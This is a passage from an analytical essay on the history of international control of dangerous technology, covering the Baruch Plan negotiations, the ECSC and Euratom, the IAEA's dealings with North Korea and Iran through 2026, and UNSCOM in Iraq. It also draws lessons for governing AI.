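Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, under which governments would destroy their stocks within three months. A press report from that week, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that governments would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to arrange exchanges of scientific information and the other to work out how to make sure states obeyed the ban. He said UN members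 should resist any attempt to weaken the Security Council's unanimity rule.

The Soviet proposal was vague about control. Wu quotes a historian who called it "no plan at all", only a few principles and two committees. At the end of July, Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace. Because the permanent members would have kept their veto, the Council could have punished a small country but not the Soviet Union or the United States.

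The proposals differed mainly in who would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after governments had agreed on a control system, including punishments, and put it into effective operation. If the arrangement collapsed before then, the Americans would still have their weapons, while the Russians would have none and foreigners would know where Soviet uranium was.

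Gromyko's proposed sequence reversed these risks. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed on how to look for secret ones. A Soviet bomb programme could have continued behind closed borders, and if the Americans suspected it, they would have had no inspectors to send and no stock of weapons to fall back on. Each government could reasonably say that the other was asking it to disarm on trust.

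### Sovereignty and economic interference

In July, Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He and his colleagues objected most persistently to international ownership. According to a New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1949, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky complained that the formula was "designed to deny the sovereignty of States". When the Security Council debated the plan in early 1947, Gromyko argued that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in the economic life of the countries where the Authority worked.

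The economic complaint had some substance. The Authority would have controlled the supply of uranium, spread the large plants among countries and owned the fuel they made. The Soviet state planned its whole economy, including its power supply, so it would have had to negotiate part of its plan with an outside body. Baruch promised "as little interference as may be" with national economic plans, but only once the Authority had whatever control it needed.

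Supporters of the plan agreed that it would take sovereignty away from states. The Spectator (1946), a British magazine, wrote that this kind of control needed an authority to which every state surrendered sovereign rights, and it praised the Americans for being ready to surrender theirs. The Soviet Union would have surrendered its rights to a body in which it expected to lose most votes. Its veto protected it against that majority, and its closed borders helped protect it against stronger militaries.

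### The vote of December 1946 and the deadlock

The commission had twelve members, the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada. In October its scientific committee reported that it found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet scientist on the committee accepted this as a "hypothetical and conditional" finding, because nearly all the information came from the United States.

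By then, Soviet officials had noticed that their position looked weak. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On 29 October, Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with bombs of their own, "and perhaps something else". On 7 November, he asked Stalin to let him add permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

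Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. An American government chronology on the ICAAD website dates the vote to 30 December 1946. Ten members approved the commission's first report, which largely followed the American plan, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some accounts, including one by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), date the approval to 31 December, but the Security Council's agenda in the United Nations records shows that this is the date of the letter in which the chairman sent the report to the Council.

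Gromyko had repeated his demand for an early ban that morning. The 85-page report instead put the ban inside one treaty covering everything, according to a news story from that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The majority's plan would have forbidden governments to use a veto to obstruct control or inspection, as well as to block punishment, according to clauses reprinted in another New Zealand paper at the National Library of New Zealand. A member could therefore not have blocked an inspection of its own territory.

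Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote, saying that the regular American delegate should take over in the Security Council. The Council reached no agreement and sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission considered and rejected twelve Soviet amendments, then approved a second report in September by ten votes to one, with the Soviet Union now voting against and Poland abstaining. The Security Council was busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, and never took up the second report.

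In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. A Soviet veto that summer stopped the Security Council from approving the three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not make anyone carry it out. Moscow had not changed its mind about the order of steps. In a draft directive of November 1948, Soviet officials told their delegation that quotas for atomic production would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November.

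### Which explanations depend on the breadth of the remit

Of the explanations for this failure, the Soviet objection to foreign ownership depends most on how much the agency was meant to control. An agency that could only inspect would have left Soviet mines and power stations in Soviet hands, and Molotov did offer inspection in November 1946. Holloway warns against reading too much into that offer, because Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. He therefore had reason to criticise Baruch and put forward a reasonable alternative whether or not he wanted an agreement. The consultants had proposed ownership to make cheating easier to detect, so a treaty without it might have been easier to sign but harder to enforce.

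A narrower remit would have done less to address Soviet secrecy. Even a treaty that banned only finished bombs would have required inspectors to search the whole country, because a government can hide a bomb or a small workshop almost anywhere.

The dispute over the veto was about how much power the Authority's supporters would have over a member. Baruch had already limited the exception to the veto to one subject, and Gromyko still rejected it. A ban on a single act would raise the same question of who could punish a permanent member that committed it. Changing the voting rule would also not have produced an army able to coerce the Soviet Union or the United States, so Baruch may have lost a good deal of Soviet goodwill over a clause that would have made little difference. Even if he had dropped it, the two sides would still have disagreed about the order of steps.

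The problem of who acts first arises whenever one party already has the thing a treaty would forbid. The proposed authority's breadth mattered here only because an organization that controls uranium supplies and runs reactors and enrichment plants takes longer to build than a team of inspectors, and the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime. A smaller authority would have shortened the wait, but one side would still have had to act before the other.

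Some of the difficulty lay in Washington. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. By then it had discharged nearly seven million people from the army, and Wu cites the view that atomic weapons mattered more to the Americans as their conventional forces shrank. In July, while the commission was meeting, American forces exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The Atomic Energy Act of that summer forbade the government to share industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. But the act also provided that an international arrangement approved by Congress or the Senate would override any conflicting provisions. It is fair to say that American leaders were willing to give up the bomb on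 conditions that they did not expect the Soviet Union to meet, and a narrower plan would also have required them to give it up.

Stalin's bomb programme is the strongest explanation for the failure of the negotiations, and the one that depends least on how much the authority would have controlled. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Any effective authority would have had to forbid that bomb, even if it left mines, reactors and power stations alone. The Carnegie Endowment gives two further Soviet motives, the loss of sovereignty and the fear that the plan would lock in the American lead, but a leader determined to have the bomb would have refused even without them.

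The evidence about Stalin is incomplete. Gromyko was recalling events forty years later, when the outcome was known. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If Stalin's decision rested partly on that belief, an American offer to disarm first might have tested it. No American government made such an offer, and Gromyko's own plan gave the Americans no way to check whether the Soviet Union had complied.

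### Lessons for other technologies

Waqar Zaidi, a historian, and Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, examined the record from 1943 to 1951 for lessons about dangerous technologies, especially AI. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and point to conflicting interests around the world, widely different expectations and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. If they are right, nobody can show that the Authority's breadth caused the plan to fail, because the plan would probably have failed even with a narrower one. The failure is also poor evidence that a narrower authority would have succeeded.

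Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They therefore draw their lessons more from how officials behaved than from the result. They find that a scheme that would normally look naive can become official policy when the danger is great enough, as when the United States formally offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body. This is encouraging for people who propose limited authorities. But support for the plan came from people with very different motives, some of them cynical, and it could vanish quickly. Baruch's appointment fits this pattern, since he made the plan more acceptable in the Senate and added the demand that Moscow criticized first.

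Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from the atomic energy of the 1940s. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI already has uses in many parts of the economy, and its supply chain looks harder to control without disrupting industry. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger obvious, but the accident risks of AI are harder to see. Other differences made agreement harder in 1946, when the two leading powers had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers of 2021 did. Still, an AI authority with an equally narrow charter would probably interfere with far more businesses than an atomic one would have in 1946, when there were no nuclear power stations to take over. The Soviet complaint about economic interference would be more justified, and other governments would have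 reason to make it too.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the episode to superintelligent AI, suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The suggestion refers to what happened later. Governments dissolved the commission in 1952 and created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. This history only partly supports the suggestion, because the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs by 1957, and the new agency did not ask any country that had bombs to give them up.

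## The European Coal and Steel Community and Euratom

In the decade after the atomic negotiations collapsed, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created two limited authorities with binding powers over their members. They signed the treaty for the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) in Paris on 18 April 1951 and the Euratom treaty in Rome in March 1957.

The ECSC, like the Atomic Development Authority, began as a way to keep the means of war out of any one country's sole control. Germany's neighbours feared that it would use its dominance in coal and steel to hold back their recovery or to rearm (Alter and Steinberg, 2007, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*). The Allies supervised German heavy industry, but by 1949 the United States clearly meant to free Germany from most controls. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister,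 proposed a common authority over the industry instead. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, drafted the scheme and hoped it would lead to a united Europe.

### The powers of the High Authority

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951; English text in CVCE, an online archive of European history) made a nine-member High Authority the ECSC's executive. Governments jointly chose eight members, who then elected the ninth. Members served for six years, took no instructions from any government and could not have business interests in coal or steel. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions were binding.

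The High Authority raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel companies. It could charge up to 1 per cent of the value of their production and needed the governments' approval only to go above that. It could fine a company that broke the pricing rules up to twice the value of the sales involved. National officials had to enforce these fines and could check only that the decision imposing them was genuine.

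A Council of ministers, one from each government, restricted the High Authority's power over production. In a serious shortage, the ministers were supposed to decide unanimously how to share out coal and steel. If they could not agree, the High Authority would divide the supply among the countries itself. In a slump, however, it could set production quotas only if the ministers approved, so disagreement among governments could prevent it from acting. Alter and Steinberg note that Monnet had written the treaty with scarcity in mind. The Dutch had insisted on a Council. The High Authority only had to consult the ministers before setting maximum or minimum prices.

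The treaty did not affect the ownership of mines and steelworks. It also gave the High Authority little power over a government that broke the rules. The High Authority could declare the government in breach, and the government could appeal to the Community's Court. With the support of two-thirds of the ministers, the High Authority could then withhold payments or let other members discriminate against that country's coal and steel. If this failed, it could only refer the matter back to the ministers.

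### The coal crisis of 1959

Governments were ignoring many of the rules well before the crisis. France kept controlling domestic steel prices, Germany was slow to break up cartels, and Italy kept its exemptions after the five-year transition had ended. Alter and Steinberg call the ECSC "mainly a paper tiger". They think that its members never really wanted a competitive market, and that the scarcity the members had feared soon ended.

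By the late 1950s, Europe had too much coal. Oil was plentiful, and falling freight costs had made American coal cheap, so even the most competitive mines in the Ruhr could not sell all their output. The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for a severe slump. This would have let it set production quotas for each company and restrict imports.

Before the vote, Belgium was desperate for help, but Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, opposed quotas and preferred taxes on competing fuels. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that the French hinted they might disobey an order to cut production because it would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

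When the ministers voted on 14 May 1959, France, Germany and Italy opposed the plan, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supported it, according to Laybourn's report in Le Monde, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959). Approval normally required four of the six governments, including one that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. The plan would have passed if either France or Germany had changed sides, but a change by Italy alone would not have been enough. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (2016) instead reports that all six governments opposed direct intervention, but Le Monde's correspondent was reporting from Strasbourg that week and named each country's vote.

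Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, told reporters that the Council had not taken away any of the High Authority's powers, but had only refused to authorise "new powers" for a plan it considered too interventionist. But quotas had been in the treaty since 1951, when the governments accepted them in principle without knowing who would lose from them. Using them in 1959 required the governments' approval again, and by then everybody knew who the losers would be.

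The High Authority could still have set minimum prices without the ministers' consent, but this would have done little good. Buyers would have turned to oil or American coal even faster, and restricting coal imports also required the ministers' approval.

Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if the meeting produced nothing. That evening the ministers agreed to help the Belgian mines. Laybourn reported that aid for partly unemployed miners would rise from 2 million to 5 million dollars, and that Belgium could subsidise its coal. The members were willing to pay to keep Belgium in, but they would not take orders about their own mines.

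The High Authority still had some power after this. In 1963, when governments could not agree on how to protect their steelmakers, it issued a recommendation setting a minimum tariff of 9 per cent. Much later, when a worldwide glut made steel prices collapse, governments found the ECSC useful for managing the industry's cuts.

### Expiry after fifty years

The ECSC treaty had a term of fifty years. EUR-Lex's official record, *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, gives its expiry date as 23 July 2002.

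An expiry date can reassure governments that they are not giving up a power forever, but the expiry of the coal and steel treaty made little difference. In 1967 the members had merged the High Authority into the Commission, which also ran their general common market. When the treaty expired, the general market's rules applied to coal and steel instead, so national governments did not regain the control they had before 1952.

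No authority like this has yet expired with nothing to replace it. If that had happened with coal, the worst result would probably have been a trade dispute. If the authority's job were to keep a weapon out of national hands, every government would know when the ban would end, and the most nervous would start preparing years earlier.

### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

Euratom is the closest that governments have come to adopting the Acheson–Lilienthal idea that an international body should own dangerous nuclear material. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. However, Article 87 gives states, companies and individuals who have properly acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long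 as they obey the rules on safeguards, supply, and health and safety.

A power company that buys enriched uranium can use it up in its reactor and keep the profits from the electricity. Euratom has legal title to the fuel but none of an owner's usual everyday control.

Euratom's Supply Agency has stronger legal rights. Article 52 gives it the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of ores and nuclear fuels from inside or outside the Community. It also has an option, detailed in Article 57, to buy what producers in member states make. These rights were meant to give all users fair access to supplies and to prevent any member from hoarding them. In practice, users have long negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the Agency to sign.

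Under Article 84, inspectors may not follow material intended for military needs once it is being specially processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment. The Community does not own this material either, because Article 86 gives it ownership only of material subject to safeguards. France was working on a bomb when it signed the treaty, and could continue that work and test a bomb in 1960 without breaking the rules.

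| | Atomic Development Authority, as proposed in 1946 | Euratom, under the treaty of 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does all the mining | States and companies run them, and the Agency has an option on the ore |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | The Authority makes and owns them | States and companies make them, the Community owns those under safeguards, and holders may use them freely |
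| Enrichment and plutonium plants | The Authority builds and runs them | States and companies build and run them |
| Nuclear weapons | No state may have them | The treaty does not forbid them |

The Community does not own the material that was the main concern of the 1946 plan. Under that plan, an independent uranium mine would have been proof of a violation. The Community lets companies run mines, so inspectors must check whether the material goes where its users declared it would.

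Euratom's inspectors have unusually strong rights. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The consultants of 1946 had suggested a similar role for judges.

### Haas and the spillover thesis

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied the ECSC's first years in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and argued that control of one sector creates pressure to control the next. He called this spillover. Companies, unions and workers who gained from common rules would come to see their future as tied to the Community, and other industries would ask for common rules of their own. The pressure also arose because industries depend on each other, and regulating one is hard while related industries stay under national control.

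Railways were a clear example. The treaty required equal freight rates for coal and steel from every member country but left transport policy to national governments, and discriminatory rates continued as a hidden subsidy for local producers. Governments considered a separate community for transport but rejected it. The coal crisis created similar pressure. Coal was losing to oil and gas, which the High Authority did not regulate. From 1960, the High Authority called for a common market in all forms of energy, but it had no means to create one.

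In both cases governments resisted real practical pressure. Haas's supporters can reply that the same six governments founded Euratom and the European Economic Community (EEC), with its general common market, only six years after the ECSC. Haas also found that national steel markets were becoming more interlinked and that interest groups were organising across borders. Neofunctionalism, the school Haas founded, was at its height until the mid-1960s, and events up to then seemed to bear the theory out, according to *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009).

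Alter and Steinberg read the same events differently. In 1954 France rejected treaties for a common defence and a political community. When governments later created the EEC, they had it cover more subjects than the ECSC but gave its institutions weaker powers of enforcement. The High Authority could fine companies and withhold money, while the EEC's Commission could only bring a case that might end in a declaration that a state had broken the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that success in coal and steel had made governments trust strong common institutions.

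In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, kept his ministers away from Community meetings for about seven months, partly to stop wider majority voting. Haas had not expected one national leader to be able to do so much. By 1975 he had published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, which attributed part of the theory's failure to people applying a Western European idea to poorer regions. European integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, and in his last book Haas withdrew his judgement that the theory was obsolete. Rosamond's *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* disputes the common charge that Haas went wrong by relying on spillover.

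This record offers some comfort to anyone who fears that a limited authority would grow into a world government. The High Authority did not gradually take over neighbouring industries. European institutions grew because governments negotiated new treaties and national parliaments ratified them. An authority that mainly forbids things would also have fewer of the beneficiaries Haas described, since few companies gain from a ban. But the comfort is limited, because European institutions did grow, and they began with a body confined to coal and steel.

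### Courts and shared membership

The ECSC's Court could annul a decision of the High Authority if it went beyond the treaty. Governments could sue, and so could companies affected by a decision. The judges could not normally reconsider the High Authority's economic judgement.

In 1954 the High Authority admitted that companies broke its rules on published prices more often than they followed them. It responded by letting them depart from their price lists by up to 2.5 per cent, an allowance known as the "Monnet Margin". French and Italian steelmakers challenged this, and the Court struck it down. Alter and Steinberg point out the irony that only the High Authority was truly held to the rules. Judicial review kept its remit from growing but also made it harder for it to adapt, while governments went on breaking the treaty with few consequences.

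The members could widen the High Authority's powers without a full new treaty, but they could not change its basic aims this way. The High Authority and five-sixths of the ministers had to propose the change jointly, the Court had to give a favourable opinion, and a large majority in the Assembly, the Community's parliament, had to approve it. The members used this procedure in 1960, according to a note in Legal Tools' *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*. The original text allowed aid for workers who lost their jobs to new technology under the Community's own programmes. The amendment extended it to workers, such as miners, who lost their jobs because the market had changed.

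The Court also kept Euratom's powers from lapsing through neglect. France argued that the Supply Agency's rights had expired because governments had not confirmed or replaced the supply rules after seven years, as the treaty envisaged. The Court ruled in 1971 that the rules remained in force, but it could not make governments use the Agency as the founders had intended.

The judges had authority partly because the same governments needed them for other things. From 1958 the three Communities shared a Court and an Assembly, and from 1967 a Council and a Commission as well. A government that defied the Court over uranium would have weakened the body that protected its farmers and exporters. Governments also had more to lose by leaving. Britain gave notice to leave Euratom and the European Union together in 2017 and left both in January 2020. A worldwide authority over one technology would start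 without these ties among its members, so a government that disliked its rulings would have much less to lose by leaving.

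## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the disarmament of Iraq

Governments from around the world founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It has never been able to rely on ties like those between the six governments behind Euratom, such as a shared court and market. The agency owns almost no nuclear material, runs no power stations and commands no soldiers. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites by agreement with the states that control them, check the nuclear material accounts and report what they find.

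### What the agency may do

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 to collect some of the nuclear powers' uranium and distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency's statute allows this, but governments preferred to trade with each other and gave it very little uranium. Since 2019 it has owned one reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, as a backup for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. Its founders also required it to respect the sovereign rights of states, and it may inspect only projects it assists or activities a state has agreed to open.

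The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the East German law gazette, prints the statute's procedure for dealing with a breach. Inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the board can cut off the agency's help, ask for the return of anything the agency supplied and suspend the state's privileges as a member, though these measures have little effect on a state that never relied on the agency's help.

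The board's 35 members decide most questions by majority, and none has a veto. Baruch had wanted the same rule for punishing violators. But the board cannot impose real penalties and depends on the Security Council for those. The statute, in the United Nations Treaty Series, describes the Council as mainly responsible for international peace. The Council's five permanent members still have vetoes.

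### Safeguards agreements

Most of the agency's inspections follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to sign a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Under a standard agreement, the government declares its nuclear material and reports every change in its stocks. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The agency sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

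The consultants of 1946 had thought this kind of accounting inadequate, and Iraq exposed its main weakness. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, south-east of Baghdad, where all the declared reactor fuel was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly enriching uranium, partly at the same centre, with electromagnetic machines like those the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel. Inspectors discovered the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the 1991 war.

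The board responded in May 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel and its factories for equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

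The protocol makes an undeclared mine a breach in itself, which recovers part of what the 1946 plan hoped to gain from ownership. More than 130 states have accepted the protocol, but a government planning a secret programme can decline to join.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted safeguards in 1992. The agency's chemical analysis soon suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the board, relying partly on American satellite photographs, demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold waste from the extraction. North Korea replied in March by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

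Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it declared that its old notice needed only one more day.

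The treaty's members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. The agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did nothing. It imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb. In a statement to the agency's board, the EU insists that North Korea must return to the treaty and can never have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It also complains that Russian officials now call North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue". In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the UN sanctions.

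North Korea used its years in the treaty to build up its nuclear industry and then became a hold-out. Once the inspectors had gone, the agency could do nothing more.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff at the end of the month for their safety. This chronology comes from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's condensed version of the agency's November 2026 report.

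In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, answered that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal in November, when the agency's board passed another resolution against the country.

Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites but kept them out of the bombed ones. By February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site at least once, except a power station under construction at Karun, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In a letter that the IAEA (2026) quotes, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under threat of attack. A second war began on 28 February, with more American and Israeli strikes. By the autumn inspectors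 could visit only the Bushehr power station.

The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it before the first attacks, enough for ten bombs if enriched further (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Tabnak reports that satellite pictures from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the material.

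Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They have still not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

As a result, the agency says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). This is much weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted any. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. In September 2026 the four Western governments leading the case against Iran acknowledged in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement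 in Iran* (2026) that the agency had "lost all visibility" of the stockpile for over a year.

On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding the breach, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three earlier meetings at which the board put off this step. Russia, China and Niger voted against. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can each veto sanctions.

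The board's previous referral, in February 2006, had more effect. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026). The agency followed the same procedure both times, but in 2006 Russia and China voted for the sanctions.

Western governments had by then found a way to restore sanctions without the risk of a Russian or Chinese veto. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under a 2015 nuclear agreement, it arranged for them to return automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, and any Western permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China reject the result as unlawful, so the effect of the restored sanctions depends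 on which governments choose to apply them.

The deadlock continued into late November 2026. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access unless it first condemned the strikes (JNS, *Iran*).

### The Special Commission's powers in Iraq

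After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council set up a much stronger inspectorate for Iraq alone. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted by 12 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, made disarmament a condition of the formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the facilities for developing and making them.

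The Council ordered the creation of a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry this out. It had 21 members, according to an account from the time on vLex, a legal database. Iraq had to declare its weapons, but the commission could also inspect any other location it chose. The IAEA handled the nuclear side with the commission's help. Iraq had to put all its material usable in nuclear weapons under the agency's "exclusive control" for removal. This gave the agency roughly the power over bomb material in one defeated country that the consultants of 1946 had wanted everywhere.

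The inspectors' remit did not cover Iraq's courts, schools or taxes, but their search reached far into the state. A factory that makes pesticide can make nerve agent, and a plant that grows microbes for animal feed can grow anthrax. Inspectors therefore visited farms, universities, breweries and ministries, questioned scientists, copied documents and installed cameras in factories. American U-2 spy planes photographed the country for them. When inspectors concluded that Iraq's security services were hiding evidence, they began to investigate those services too, including the units that guarded President Saddam Hussein. Each step followed from the task of finding banned weapons. The Council had required the removal of every such weapon, so the search had no obvious end.

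### What the commission destroyed and how Iraq obstructed it

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making it. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq. For four years Iraq denied having made biological weapons, while UNSCOM collected evidence that it had imported far more microbial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme in July 1995. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it also admitted to filling weapons with biological agents. In 1996 inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, the main plant for producing those agents.

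Iraq resisted the inspections from the beginning. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. That September Iraqi guards held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents about the nuclear programme. In 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors out and barred the UN Special Commission from presidential palaces. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to the palaces in February 1998, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors. Iraq stopped cooperating again within months.

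The inspectors had no power to force their way into a site. When Iraq gave way, it was usually because the Council was united or American bombers were within reach. American, British and French aircraft attacked Iraq in January 1993, after a series of disputes that included limits on the commission's flights. In December 1998 the commission's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. American and British forces then bombed the country for four nights, without a new vote in the Council and over Russian and Chinese objections. The bombing was meant to support the inspections but ended them, as bombing later did in Iran. The inspectors had left just before the attack, and Iraq did not let any back in until November 2002.

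### Inspectors and national intelligence

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on those of its members. Governments lent it staff and paid many of their salaries. From 1996, some teams carried radio scanners to learn how Iraqi guards moved documents before an inspection, and they needed outside help to decode and translate the recordings.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that American agencies had used the commission's equipment and access to listen to Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Butler denied knowingly allowing this. Many of the targets bombed in December 1998 were headquarters of security units that the inspectors had studied. Some of what the American government knew about those units must have come from its own sources, and outsiders cannot tell how much came from the commission. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors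 of spying, and the reports made the charge hard to dismiss.

The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The UN paid them directly, which removed the most obvious conflict of loyalty, but the commission still needed governments to supply satellite pictures and tips.

According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026), Iran now accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and says that inspections during a war would help its enemies choose targets. The article offers no evidence for the accusation against Grossi. The argument about targets is stronger, because the governments that bombed Iran's sites would like to know what is left in them.

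### The human cost of the sanctions

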